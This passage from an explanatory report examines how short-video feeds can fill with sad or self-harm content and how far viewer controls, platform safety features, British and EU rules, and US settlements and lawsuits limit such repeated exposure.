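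These objections affect only a few of the 19 failures on Instagram. Meta also says that teenagers now see less sensitive content and spend less time on the app at night. Those changes would measure success better than a count of features, but Meta gives no figures in the statement Duffy quotes. If Meta kept a holdout group, it could publish how teenagers with the protections compare with those without them.

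TikTok said an internal review had confirmed that its features were working as intended. Snapchat said many of the findings came from deliberate attempts to bypass protections rather than from typical use. Snapchat's argument is a weak defence of features meant to stop determined teenagers, but a stronger one of features meant to protect people from content they aren't looking for.

The researchers are not entirely neutral. Arturo Béjar, who co-wrote the report, is a former Meta employee and whistleblower, and i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* reports that the nonprofit Heat Initiative supported the project. But who ran the tests first matters less than whether others can repeat them, and most are simple enough to repeat.

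Safeguards that were on by default worked best. Instagram automatically makes new teenage accounts private, and TikTok gives children under 13 a version without search or messaging. Edelson's main lesson is that making the safest option the default works very well. Dispersion could also work as a default, since viewers wouldn't have to find or turn on a setting.

An earlier report, Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), came closer to testing a safeguard of this kind. Béjar tested Instagram's protections, and a group at New York University and Northeastern then checked the tests. According to tech360.tv, one feature meant to redirect teenagers who were viewing too much self-harm content never triggered. Meta called the report "misleading" and "speculative", the San Antonio Observer reports.

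A feature that never triggers in tests may be broken, or the test accounts may not have seen enough self-harm content to set it off. If Meta published the threshold, researchers could build an account that should exceed it and check whether the feature triggers. Few teenagers would limit their viewing of self-harm videos to stay just under the threshold, so secrecy is less useful here than it is for filters that people try to evade.

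Teenagers also cannot tell whether their own settings work. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Necessary Evil*, watched 11 people aged 14 to 17 attempt six privacy and safety tasks on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. They argue that testing features one by one cannot establish whether teenagers are protected, and that platforms should have to show that a protective action took effect and lasts. For example, after someone resets their feed, the app could show how the mix of topics changed over the following week, which would reveal whether the reset had done nothing.

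## Can viewers steer the feed themselves?

Viewers can steer a feed to some extent, provided they notice how it is changing and keep correcting it. In the most careful test on TikTok, skipping cooking videos roughly halved their share of the feed, and pressing "Not interested" cut it by 84%. But the test did not cover sad videos, and the 84% reduction came from pressing the button every time, which someone in a low mood may not manage.

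### What each tool changes

Not every platform offers all of these tools.

| Tool | What it changes | How often the viewer must act |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping | Gives the system a short watch time, which suggests a lack of interest | At every unwanted video |
| "Not interested" | Tells the system directly to show fewer videos like this one | At every unwanted video |
| Keyword filter | Keeps out videos that contain chosen words or hashtags | Once, plus updates |
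| Topic slider | Raises or lowers the amount of a broad subject | Once |
| Deleting watch history | Removes past views from the record the system learns from | At each clean-up |
| Pausing watch history | Stops new views from joining that record | Once |
| Resetting the feed | Sets the old record aside so that recommendations start again | At each reset |
| Non-personalised feed | Ranks videos without using the person's behaviour | Once |

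A topic slider helps only if the platform offers a topic that matches the problem, and sad videos appear under many topics. To delete a bad week from their watch history, viewers have to scroll back through that week's videos. Pausing the history leaves the old record in place, so a feed that already shows sad videos may keep showing them.

A non-personalised feed, which some laws require platforms to offer, cannot respond to how long a viewer lingers on a video. It could still include harmful videos if they are widely popular, and some of the self-harm posts that the Molly Rose Foundation found on TikTok had over a million likes.

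A keyword filter can block a video before it plays while leaving the rest of the feed personalised. Parents can also set one for a teenager, according to a guide attached to TikTok's *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025). But like other word filters, a keyword filter would block some recovery stories and miss coded terms.

### A controlled test on TikTok

In a 2026 study of cooking, fitness and sports-betting videos, Kaplan and colleagues showed how quickly a feed personalises. They also tested how well viewers can undo this. They ran the TikTok app on simulated Android phones and used software to swipe and tap. The software signalled a lack of interest either implicitly, by skipping a video within two seconds, or explicitly, by marking it "Not interested".

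Two new accounts can receive different feeds by chance, so it is hard to tell whether pressing a button changed a feed. The researchers dealt with this by cloning accounts. They recorded the messages the app sent TikTok about what one account had watched, edited them to look as if they came from a new account, and resent them. To test the method, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history. The researchers could then give several accounts the same history and vary only what each did next.

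In the first experiment, all the accounts started with a history of watching cooking videos. Two kept watching them, two skipped them, and two watched each one and then marked it "Not interested".

| Response to cooking videos | Share of the next 200 videos | Number per account |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching | 30.5% | 61 |
| Skipped | 16% | 32 |
| Watched, then "Not interested" | 4.75% | 9 or 10 |

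The accounts that used the button pressed it only about ten times each and ended up with no more cooking videos, allowing for chance, than accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The button worked even though the accounts had watched the videos first, so someone who lingers on a sad video and then regrets it may still be able to correct their feed.

These percentages come from one topic and two accounts per behaviour. The researchers then ran 15 larger experiments, five for each topic. Both methods reduced the unwanted topic in all of them, and "Not interested" did significantly better than skipping in 10 and about the same in the other five. These experiments had no accounts that kept watching the topic, so they don't show whether the 84% reduction would hold for fitness or betting.

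In the UCLA audit, avoidant accounts received fewer mental-health videos than passive ones, even with the seven-second minimum. Kaplan's accounts skipped much faster, so their results are a better guide to what skipping can do. The *Washington Post* estimated that it takes about two skips to undo the effect of watching one mental-health video, but its calculation is doubtful.

### How long does the effect last?

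In the final stage, the researchers had half of the accounts that had been rejecting a topic watch it again, while the other half kept rejecting it. The researchers called it a "relapse" if the accounts that resumed watching received significantly more of the topic over the next 200 videos.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
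| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

"Not interested" seems to give more lasting protection than skipping, with 5 relapses in 15 runs compared with 11 for skipping. This could matter for people whose low mood comes and goes. Someone who marked sad videos "Not interested" during a good week might get fewer of them when they next felt like lingering.

According to the paper's abstract, a topic dominated many accounts' feeds again once they stopped indicating disinterest. But these accounts had also started watching the topic again. No account stopped pressing the button and then ignored the topic, so the study doesn't show whether the effect wears off without renewed interest, or how quickly. It also covers only a short stretch of viewing, as the typical TikTok user would watch 200 videos in just over two days.

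A relapse also does not show that TikTok had stored the old interest, because a new account that started watching cooking videos would soon receive more of them too. To tell a stored interest from a newly learned one, the researchers would have needed to compare the returning accounts with new accounts that began watching the topic at the same time.

The test for a relapse was also strict. If an account that went back to a topic received 22 videos on it, and one that kept rejecting it received 10, the difference would not have counted as a relapse. The topic may therefore have returned noticeably in some of the runs classed as having no relapse.

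### An earlier test on YouTube

An older audit of YouTube reached a similar result. For Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, the data come from August 2022, so the buttons may work differently now. Each automated account watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, for up to 30 minutes each. It then tried one way of getting rid of them, over and over:

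- watching politically neutral news instead
- disliking videos it had already watched
- deleting those videos from its watch history
- pressing "Not interested" on a recommendation
- pressing "Don't recommend channel"
- opening a recommended video and disliking it

"Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. That is close to the 84% reduction for cooking on TikTok, although the two studies measured the reduction differently.

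None of the six methods significantly reduced how often the topic appeared in the list of recommendations beside a video. Watching videos about the topic had not made it much more common in that list to begin with. This fits Habib and Nithyanand's finding that most of the extra sadness in such lists came from the video on the screen. Someone who wants a more cheerful list may do better to open a different video than to press a button. TikTok and YouTube Shorts have no such list, so the result may not apply to them.

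Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44% did not know "Not interested" existed. Of those who knew about it, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, so slightly under half of all participants had tried the most effective tool. They rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5 on average, and rated "Don't recommend channel" higher, although that tool had done worse in the audit.

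On TikTok, the button may be even less familiar because viewers have to press and hold the video or open the "Share" menu to find it, and "Share" is an odd place for an option to reject a video.

Many people say these buttons do nothing, including some of the TikTok users whom Milton and colleagues interviewed. Kaplan and colleagues argue that both findings can be right, because the buttons can reduce a topic by less than people expect. Someone who presses "Not interested" may expect never to see the topic again, and will notice the next video about it more than the ones that didn't appear. Real users are also less consistent than software and have longer viewing histories. The test accounts had to undo the effect of a few hundred videos, whereas Amy Russell's interest in ADHD videos had built up over two years.

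### What states allege about TikTok's reset button

In March 2023, TikTok launched a feature called "Refresh your For You feed". The company told users that they would see content as if they had "just signed up for TikTok", and that their new interactions would then shape their recommendations. A spokesperson suggested that the feature could help vulnerable people who wanted to get away from what they were seeing.

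Several US states say that the feature does much less than this. The most specific account comes from the Hawaii Attorney General (2025), whose complaint alleges that:

- the reset lasts for only 200 videos, after which the system goes back to using the person's old data
- advertisements continue to reflect the old data throughout
- TikTok made the feature hard to find and did not offer it to everyone

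The North Carolina Department of Justice (2024) similarly alleges that TikTok put the feature behind a complex series of menus. The Washington Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* alleges that users soon ended up back in the same rabbit hole. These claims are separate from New York's allegation that TikTok gave some users a placebo version that did nothing.

Hawaii's complaint also quotes a TikTok product director, who wrote in an internal chat in May 2022 that teams "may be considering" ways to "add friction" that might limit how many people used the feature. The message is suggestive, but it was sent ten months before the launch and does not show what TikTok decided.

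If the 200-video limit is real, the reset would do little to change a feed in the long run. Suppose someone watches 90 videos a day and each view loses half its weight every 30 days. When the old record returns, the 200 videos watched since the reset would make up about 5% of the total weight. If views lost half their weight every seven days instead, the share would be about 20%.

TikTok has rejected the states' lawsuits in general terms. Its spokesperson Alex Haurek said the company believes many of the claims are "inaccurate and misleading", Egypt Independent reports. In a North Carolina filing, TikTok argued that Restricted Mode and its parental controls work as it said they would, and that a tool can fall short of what a state wants without making the company's description false. A judge refused to dismiss the case and TikTok appealed, according to Carolina Journal's *TikTok asks top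 NC court to take up state's lawsuit*. The judge's refusal does not settle whether the allegations are true.

TikTok's argument is reasonable for a tool it said would "limit" mature content, since limiting does not mean removing. It would be harder to apply to Refresh, because most people who read that their feed will start again as if they were new users would not expect their old habits to return after two days.

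A temporary reset has some merit, because people may press the button by accident or miss their old feed. But TikTok could tell them how long the reset lasts and ask whether they want to make it permanent.

Outside researchers could test Hawaii's main allegation by giving two accounts the same history, resetting one, and having both watch every video for the same few seconds. The result would support the allegation if the old topic stayed out of the reset account's feed for 200 videos and then came back.

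Even a permanent reset has a drawback for someone who feels low, because a new account's feed is easier to steer. If they linger on sad videos after the reset, the feed might fill with them again faster than before. Resetting probably works best once the low mood has passed.

### Why the tools may fail the people who need them most

Depression often reduces energy and motivation, and the best-tested tool requires repeated effort. PetaPixel's *Newly Unsealed Videos Shows TikTok Staff Worrying That App Keeps Young Users* (2025) reports that TikTok has more than 70 tools and settings for safety and well-being. That is a lot to search through for someone who is scrolling because they can't face doing anything else.

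The viewer also has to want the videos gone. The teenager who told Winstone and colleagues that she found videos about self-hatred relatable would have had little reason to press "Not interested" at the time, though she might have a month later.

Drift is also hard for a viewer to notice. In the toy feed from the first section, a person who watches 40 videos in each round would see two sad ones at first, then about four, then seven. No single increase is very striking, and the viewer has no other feed to compare it with. A TikTok employee quoted in the Hawaii Attorney General's complaint did notice the effect, but had set up a test account to look for it. After following several accounts with sad themes, the employee took 20 minutes to reach a "negative" filter bubble, and reported feeling sadder despite having been in high spirits.

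Finally, skipping and "Not interested" work only after the video has appeared. Liu and colleagues note that earlier research on YouTube's controls made the same criticism. The TikTok accounts that got rid of cooking videos still had to see about ten of them. That delay is harmless for cooking videos, but with self-harm content the first video may do the damage. Kaplan's accounts also watched each video before marking it, so the study doesn't show how well the button works for someone who presses it in the first second.

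Tools that only need to be set up once avoid some of these problems. A person could turn on a keyword filter or a non-personalised feed when they feel well, and it would still be working when they feel worse. A friend, parent or therapist could help set it up. These tools would not help people who don't see the problem coming, and Kaplan's experiments did not test either of them.

Therapists could also help people change their feeds as part of treatment. A 2026 trial added this kind of support to cognitive therapy, but it provides very weak evidence because it had only 50 participants. If they were split equally between two groups, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations. That is around eight times the size of the links between mood and negative web pages in Kelly and Sharot's larger browsing study.

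The trial also used a new scale, so it is unclear how much a better score would mean for someone's depression. A more convincing trial would use an established measure of depression, give both groups the same amount of time with a therapist, and record what appeared in their feeds. Without the last two, people might improve because of the extra attention while their feeds stayed the same.

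## What do courts and regulators require?

Britain comes closest to regulating repeated exposure. Its rules for children's feeds cover content that promotes depression and despair, which may do harm mainly when a child sees a lot of it, but they set no numerical limit. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to mental well-being, but it sets no numerical limit either. In the United States, the main changes so far come from jury verdicts and from settlements that restrict teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook more than the content they see there.

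A law can regulate single items by banning a video or keeping it from children. It can regulate repetition by limiting how much of one theme a person sees. Or it can regulate design features such as autoplay, personalised ranking and age checks.

| | Single items | Repetition | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Keeps content that encourages suicide or self-harm from children | Makes content that promotes despair less prominent, with no set limit | Risk assessments, age checks, rules for recommender systems |
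| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content only | Only as a risk that platforms must assess and reduce | Recommender systems, a non-personalised option, safety of minors |
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google | No | No | Negligent design |
| Meta's settlements with US states | Meta's existing standards for teenagers | No cap in Meta's summary | Time limits, a night block, an optional non-personalised feed |
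| Kids Online Safety Act (a US bill) | No direct ban | Possibly, through a duty of care | Yes |

### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. According to evidence at the inquest into her death, which ended in September 2022, she had saved, liked or shared 16,300 posts on Instagram in her last six months. Of these, 2,100 (about 13%) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, an average of 11 to 12 a day.

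The figures count only posts she responded to. They don't show what share of her feed was about these subjects, so they can't be compared with the percentages from TikTok feeds in earlier sections.

The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly Russell died from an act of self-harm "while suffering from depression and the negative effects of on-line content". He found it likely that the material had affected her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". "More than minimal" is the usual legal test at an inquest, and meeting it means that the contribution was probably real and not trivial, without establishing how large it was. Walker named both her illness and the content, and did not treat either as the only cause.

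The coroner's later report to the companies and the government described something close to a feedback loop. He wrote that algorithms had led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, "some of which were selected and provided without Molly requesting them". He also criticised the lack of a "counterbalance of normality", which is roughly what dispersion is meant to provide.

Walker suggested that the government consider separate platforms for children and adults, age checks, and rules on the algorithms that select content. A coroner can't order these measures. Recipients of a coroner's report have to reply to it, but they don't have to follow its recommendations.

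### What Britain's children's codes cover

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act the following year. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it, and the duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. The Act sorts legal but harmful content into three groups:

- **Primary priority content** includes pornography and content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Platforms must prevent children of any age from encountering it.
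- **Priority content** includes bullying, hateful abuse, serious violence and dangerous challenges. Platforms must protect the age groups at risk from it.
- **Non-designated content** is anything else that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children in the UK.

Ofcom has put content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair in the third group. Its reasoning is that the harm may come from accumulation.

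The codes set out how recommender systems can meet the Act's duties. A service whose feed poses enough risk should keep likely suicide and self-harm content out of children's feeds, and should make likely depressive content less prominent or leave it out. Children should also have a way to tell the system that they don't want a recommended video, such as a "Not interested" button. A company may protect children in another way, but it must then show that its method meets the Act's duties.

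The requirement to make such content "less prominent" is loose. A small ranking penalty would seem to satisfy it, although that helps least the children who linger most on such videos. The codes don't require a cap on how many a child sees. The category also covers only content that *promotes* despair, so most breakup songs and videos about loneliness presumably fall outside it, even if a child sees 50 in an evening.

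Adults get much less protection than children. Encouraging someone to seriously harm themselves is a crime whatever the viewer's age, so platforms have to deal with that content for everyone. For legal content, the Act relies mostly on tools that the largest services must offer and adults can choose to use.

### Enforcement in Britain

These requirements depend on a platform knowing which users are children. On 16 July 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether TikTok protects children as the Act requires, focusing particularly on how it checks age. TikTok relies partly on "age inference", estimating a person's age from their behaviour on the app. According to *TikTok’s child safety measures* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, Ofcom's director for strategy and research said the regulator's guidance does not list this as an effective method. TikTok said it was "confident" that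 it met its obligations.

If the system classified a 15-year-old as an adult, they would get an adult's feed, no matter how good the children's version is. So the investigation, though mainly about age, also matters for depressive content.

Ofcom has also had to go to court to defend its right to collect data. In February 2026, it asked Meta, TikTok and X how many posts they had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content. The three companies challenged the requests, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, summarises their arguments:

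- X called its notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator.
- Meta said that Ofcom wanted detailed information about seven of its services without a clearly defined purpose.
- TikTok said that Ofcom had bypassed a separate monitoring regime that has its own safeguards.

Ofcom replied that it needed the figures to judge whether the new rules were working and had already narrowed its requests. The High Court dismissed the challenge on 30 October, rejecting the argument that the requests were disproportionate, as The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reports. TikTok said it was considering the judgment.

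The ruling lets Ofcom find out things that outside audits can't, but a count of exposed users would reveal little about repetition. Suppose one platform shows a single self-harm video to each of 100,000 children, and another shows 200 to each of 5,000. The count would make the second platform look 20 times safer, even though it showed ten times as many videos, all to a small group who may be the most vulnerable. Ofcom would learn more by asking how many children had feeds in which one sensitive theme made up more than, say, a quarter of the videos in a week.

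A separate case could affect how much companies fear the regulator. The Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of a company's "qualifying worldwide revenue", whichever is greater. In October, Meta asked the High Court to limit how Ofcom calculates this maximum and the fees that fund the regime. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court*, reports that the company wants fees and penalties to reflect regulated services in the countries where they operate. Under Meta's approach, the maximum fine for a company with £100 billion in worldwide revenue, 4% of it from Britain, would fall from £10 billion to £400 million. Ofcom points out that the rules set only the maximum, not the fine it would actually impose. The court had not ruled on Meta's challenge when it decided the data case.

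Ofcom opened its first formal investigation of Meta under the Online Safety Act in October. The British government has also announced a ban on social media for under-16s. If the ban takes effect, the children's codes would mostly protect 16- and 17-year-olds on these platforms, along with younger children who get round it.

### The European Union

The Digital Services Act mostly regulates platforms' systems. It requires platforms to act on illegal content when someone reports it, but no article limits how many lawful videos about feeling hopeless a feed may contain.

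The heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. Four of the duties bear on sad feeds:

- Platforms must assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to minors and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, for instance by changing their recommender systems.
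- Any platform that minors can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security.
- The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. On TikTok, this replaces the personalised For You feed with videos that are popular locally and around the world.
- An independent auditor must check each of the largest platforms every year.

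The risk duty covers adults as well as children, which is an advantage over the British codes, but it is vague. A platform could conclude that its feed poses little risk to people in low mood, and the European Commission would then have to show that this assessment, or the platform's response to the risk, was inadequate. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

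The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors advise platforms to reduce the risk of children getting stuck in rabbit holes, and to rely more on what children explicitly say they want than on signals from their behaviour. Relying less on watch time would weaken the feedback loop, and platforms could do it without inferring a child's mental health, which data-protection law restricts. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms meet their duties.

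The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May. Both cases cover rabbit holes and addictive design as well as the protection of minors. They have moved faster on some issues than others:

- In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that both companies had made it too hard for researchers to get public data.
- In February 2026, it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law. It pointed to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system.

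After a preliminary finding, the company can see the evidence and respond, or offer binding commitments, before the Commission makes a final decision. The February finding concerns compulsive use more than the content of the videos. If TikTok added breaks and turned off autoplay, someone who lingered on sad videos might watch less but still see mostly sad ones.

### The verdicts against Meta and Google

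In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their platforms. The jury awarded $6 million to the plaintiff, a woman of 20, who said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube in childhood and had anxiety and depression. Jones and Stempel reported for Reuters on 26 August 2026 that both companies plan to appeal.

The jury decided a claim about design, so its verdict doesn't establish that sad or self-harm videos harmed the plaintiff. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, but it matters because thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and a thousand awards of the same size would cost $6 billion.

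Meta also lost a case New Mexico brought over the company's claims about safety. In March, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. In August, a judge found that the company had created a public nuisance, added $567 million, and ordered it to introduce safety measures for young people.

### What Meta agreed to

By then, Meta was preparing for a larger trial against other states, which accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from under-13s without their parents' consent. The trial began on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later with settlements worth up to about $18 billion. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

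Meta's main settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Texas settled separately for just over $1 billion. Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the main settlement the day the parties announced it, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026).

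Most of the new rules limit how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. The daily limit is two hours across both apps combined, and neither app's feed works between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these limits. Prompts appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

Such limits reduce how many sad videos a teenager can watch, but not their share of the feed.

Meta (2026) says it will keep its current content standards for teenagers and regularly evaluate how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences. Those standards seem to include its existing policy, which aims to hide posts about self-harm from under-18s. If they do, the states can now hold the company to that policy. In its summary, Meta doesn't mention a limit on how many permitted posts about sadness a teenager may see in a row.

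Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director who co-wrote the audit of child safety features, sees this as the agreement's main flaw. He told Ortutay (2026), in *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". He prefers the rules on age checks, which include measurable goals and independent testing. A similar goal for feeds might have been that no more than 1% of teenagers see a feed in which over a quarter of posts concern a sensitive theme.

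Teenagers can make a non-personalised feed their default, and parents can require it. Otherwise, personalised recommendations stay on. Meta will remind teenagers of the option from time to time.

This feed may attract few teenagers. A former Instagram data scientist testified that only 0.165% of teenagers turned on an earlier optional feature that prompted them to take a break, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. The reminders and parents' power to require the feed should raise its use above that rate, but teenagers whose parents don't use the controls would gain little.

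*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), a response from the privacy group EPIC, criticises the settlement for letting Meta continue to use behavioural data to keep people on its apps. EPIC would prefer a default feed, for both adults and children, that uses only the preferences a person has expressed. This resembles the European Commission's advice and would let people ask for videos about loneliness if they want them.

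An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years, although most of the obligations last for ten. The auditor can question staff and see relevant company data, systems and records, except legally privileged material. It reports to a committee of state attorneys general, which should make it harder for Meta to leave a feature broken for years. Summaries of its reports will later be made public.

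The auditor checks whether Meta keeps to the terms, so if the terms don't limit repetition, Meta could pass every audit while some teenagers' feeds still showed mostly sad content. A planned research foundation will receive data from consenting users and might reveal more about those feeds.

### Which rivals the last $5.3 billion depends on

Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years whatever happens. The other $5.3 billion depends on its competitors. Meta, EPIC, and Jones and Stempel name these as YouTube and TikTok, while Platformer adds Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

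In Meta's account, which is the most detailed, YouTube and TikTok must each adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and make a payment matching the $5.3 billion. Half of the conditional money depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's, so none depends on Snap. However, this account comes from a press release that also urges YouTube and TikTok to sign up. The court's judgment would settle the terms, even if it conflicts with Meta's summary.

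Whether the rivals join affects teenagers as well as state budgets. If they do, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If they don't, Meta has to keep the time limit and night block for only five years. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. That is a fair concern, since a teenager who moved from Instagram to TikTok could just as easily end up with a feed that fills with sad videos.

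### A duty of care

Congress could set one rule for every platform. The Kids Online Safety Act, a Senate bill, would require companies to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as anxiety, depression and compulsive use. The House of Representatives did not pass it in 2024, and its sponsors, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, have reintroduced it.

In June 2026, the House passed its own bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act. Carville reports that it includes most of the Senate bill but leaves out the duty of care because of concerns about free speech. On 5 August, a Senate committee advanced the original version, which includes the duty. The two chambers must agree on a single text before either bill can become law.

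A duty of care requires a company to act reasonably given what it knows, but doesn't prescribe specific measures. Suppose a platform's own tests show that capping sad posts at one in ten halves the number of teenagers with mostly sad feeds, with few drawbacks. The platform would then find it hard to justify not using the cap. Blackburn argues that the duty would help prevent experiments like TikTok's holdout.

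The same flexibility makes the duty hard to follow. Researchers can't yet say how much sad content is harmful, or to whom, so a company would have to guess what a regulator will later call reasonable. The easiest way to avoid liability might be to hide everything about depression, including videos that help. The version reintroduced in 2025 partly addresses this by stating that platforms need not stop minors from deliberately searching for content. But most teenagers who see self-harm content don't search for it, and presumably many who come across recovery stories don't either.

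### Free speech

The First Amendment limits how the US government can regulate speech, and platforms argue that their choice of what to recommend is protected speech. The Supreme Court partly agreed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), saying that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond solely to how people behave online.

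Watch time drives much of a short-video feed's ranking, but the company also excludes some videos and spaces out others because of what they show. These safeguards may strengthen the platform's claim to free-speech protection, because they express a view about what people should see.

Laws that single out a subject are especially vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies mostly showed correlation and not that the games caused harm. Much of the research on sad content is also correlational. A law requiring platforms to show teenagers fewer videos about depression would therefore be hard to defend in court, even though it would target the problem most directly.

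Supporters of regulation reply that a law can address how feeds choose content without naming any subject. It could limit every theme to a quarter of a minor's recommendations, or stop platforms from treating watch time as a sign of interest. Such a rule would probably have a better chance in court. But it would also restrict teenagers who are happy watching only football, and a platform could still object that the government was interfering with how it arranges speech.

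Europe and Britain protect free expression too, but their courts generally allow restrictions that are proportionate to a legitimate aim. This helps explain why Britain could write a rule about despair while the US House removed a much more general duty.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. So if a user posts a harmful video, people generally can't sue the platform for hosting it. Without this protection, platforms might remove anything that could lead to a lawsuit, including people's accounts of their own suicidal thoughts.

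Platforms argue that recommending a video is part of publishing it, and a federal appeals court agreed in *Force v. Facebook* (2019). Another disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a dangerous challenge that TikTok's feed had recommended to a 10-year-old who later died. It reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression, as *Moody* suggests, then so are its recommendations, and Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. On this view, claiming free-speech protection for a feed weakens a company's claim to immunity. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

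Plaintiffs have begun to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment by suing over platform design. Platformer notes that judges and juries have begun to accept that neither one protects harmful design features. Meta appealed on Section 230 before the states' trial, but EPIC reports that the appeals court said it had no jurisdiction at that stage. The states' case then settled, so it produced no appellate ruling on the issue.

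The design argument works well for compulsive use. Endless scrolling can keep a teenager awake whatever the videos show, so a court can judge the feature without judging any video. The argument works less well for a feed that has filled with sad videos, because the alleged harm then comes from their content, and a platform can argue that the claim is really about other people's posts. A plaintiff could answer that no single post did the damage and that only the platform decided to show 200 of them to the same person. *Anderson* supports that answer and *Force* counts against it, so the outcome may depend on where in the country someone sues.

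## What does protection cost in free choice and privacy?

Protection interferes least with free choice and privacy when a platform limits how many sad videos it recommends close together, tells viewers about the limit and lets adults turn it off. It interferes most when the platform estimates who is depressed and stores the result. Any limit will probably also hold back some videos that help people cope, because software can't reliably identify them.

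### The case for leaving adults alone

Suppose a 40-year-old whose marriage has ended watches videos about divorce every evening. She may want comfort, words for what she feels, or the company of people in the same position. Nobody stops her from rereading a sad novel or playing the same song 20 times. She also knows why she is watching the videos, while the company that runs the platform does not.

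A hidden cap overrides her choice. If it cuts the divorce videos in her feed from 18 in 40 to 4 in 40, she can't object, because she doesn't know it has happened. She may conclude that few people feel as she does. The cap would also have the most effect on people with depression, most of whom can decide for themselves what to watch. The evidence that ordinary sad videos do harm is weak, so it seems fair to ask whoever wants the cap to justify it.

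The usual reply is that she never asked for 18 divorce videos; she lingered on some, and the system supplied more. On this view, watch time measures what held her attention, which may differ from what she would choose on reflection. A cap also leaves her free to search for such videos or follow the people who make them.

### Does watch time show what people want?

Ranking videos by watch time has some merit. According to one explanation described in *Agentic AI* (2026), platforms adopted it because ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and people were less likely to finish a video that had tricked them. The paper adds that researchers still disagree about whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that people don't value in retrospect.

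A small field study offers some evidence that the two can be separated. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts with 15 people over 10 days. Users wrote down what they wanted to see more or less of, and the extension steered the feed accordingly. It also prompted one group to reconsider while browsing. The other group had to remember to update their preferences and start the steering themselves.

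| | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to stated preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

In the last two rows, wanted videos made up 20.3% of the feed and 21.0% of the viewing time without prompts, so people watched them roughly 4% longer than the rest. A system that relied on watch time could hardly have distinguished them. With prompts, people watched the wanted videos about 46% longer than the rest. These figures come from group averages in a tiny study that wasn't about sad videos, and a video nobody asked for isn't necessarily unwelcome, but they fit the reply quite well.

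A larger test on Twitter fits it less well. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more sadness, by 0.22 standard deviations. Yet when users were asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, they rated that feed's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, though they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. So a ranking can favour sadder posts without making people less satisfied overall, although these averages don't show how people felt about the sad tweets themselves.

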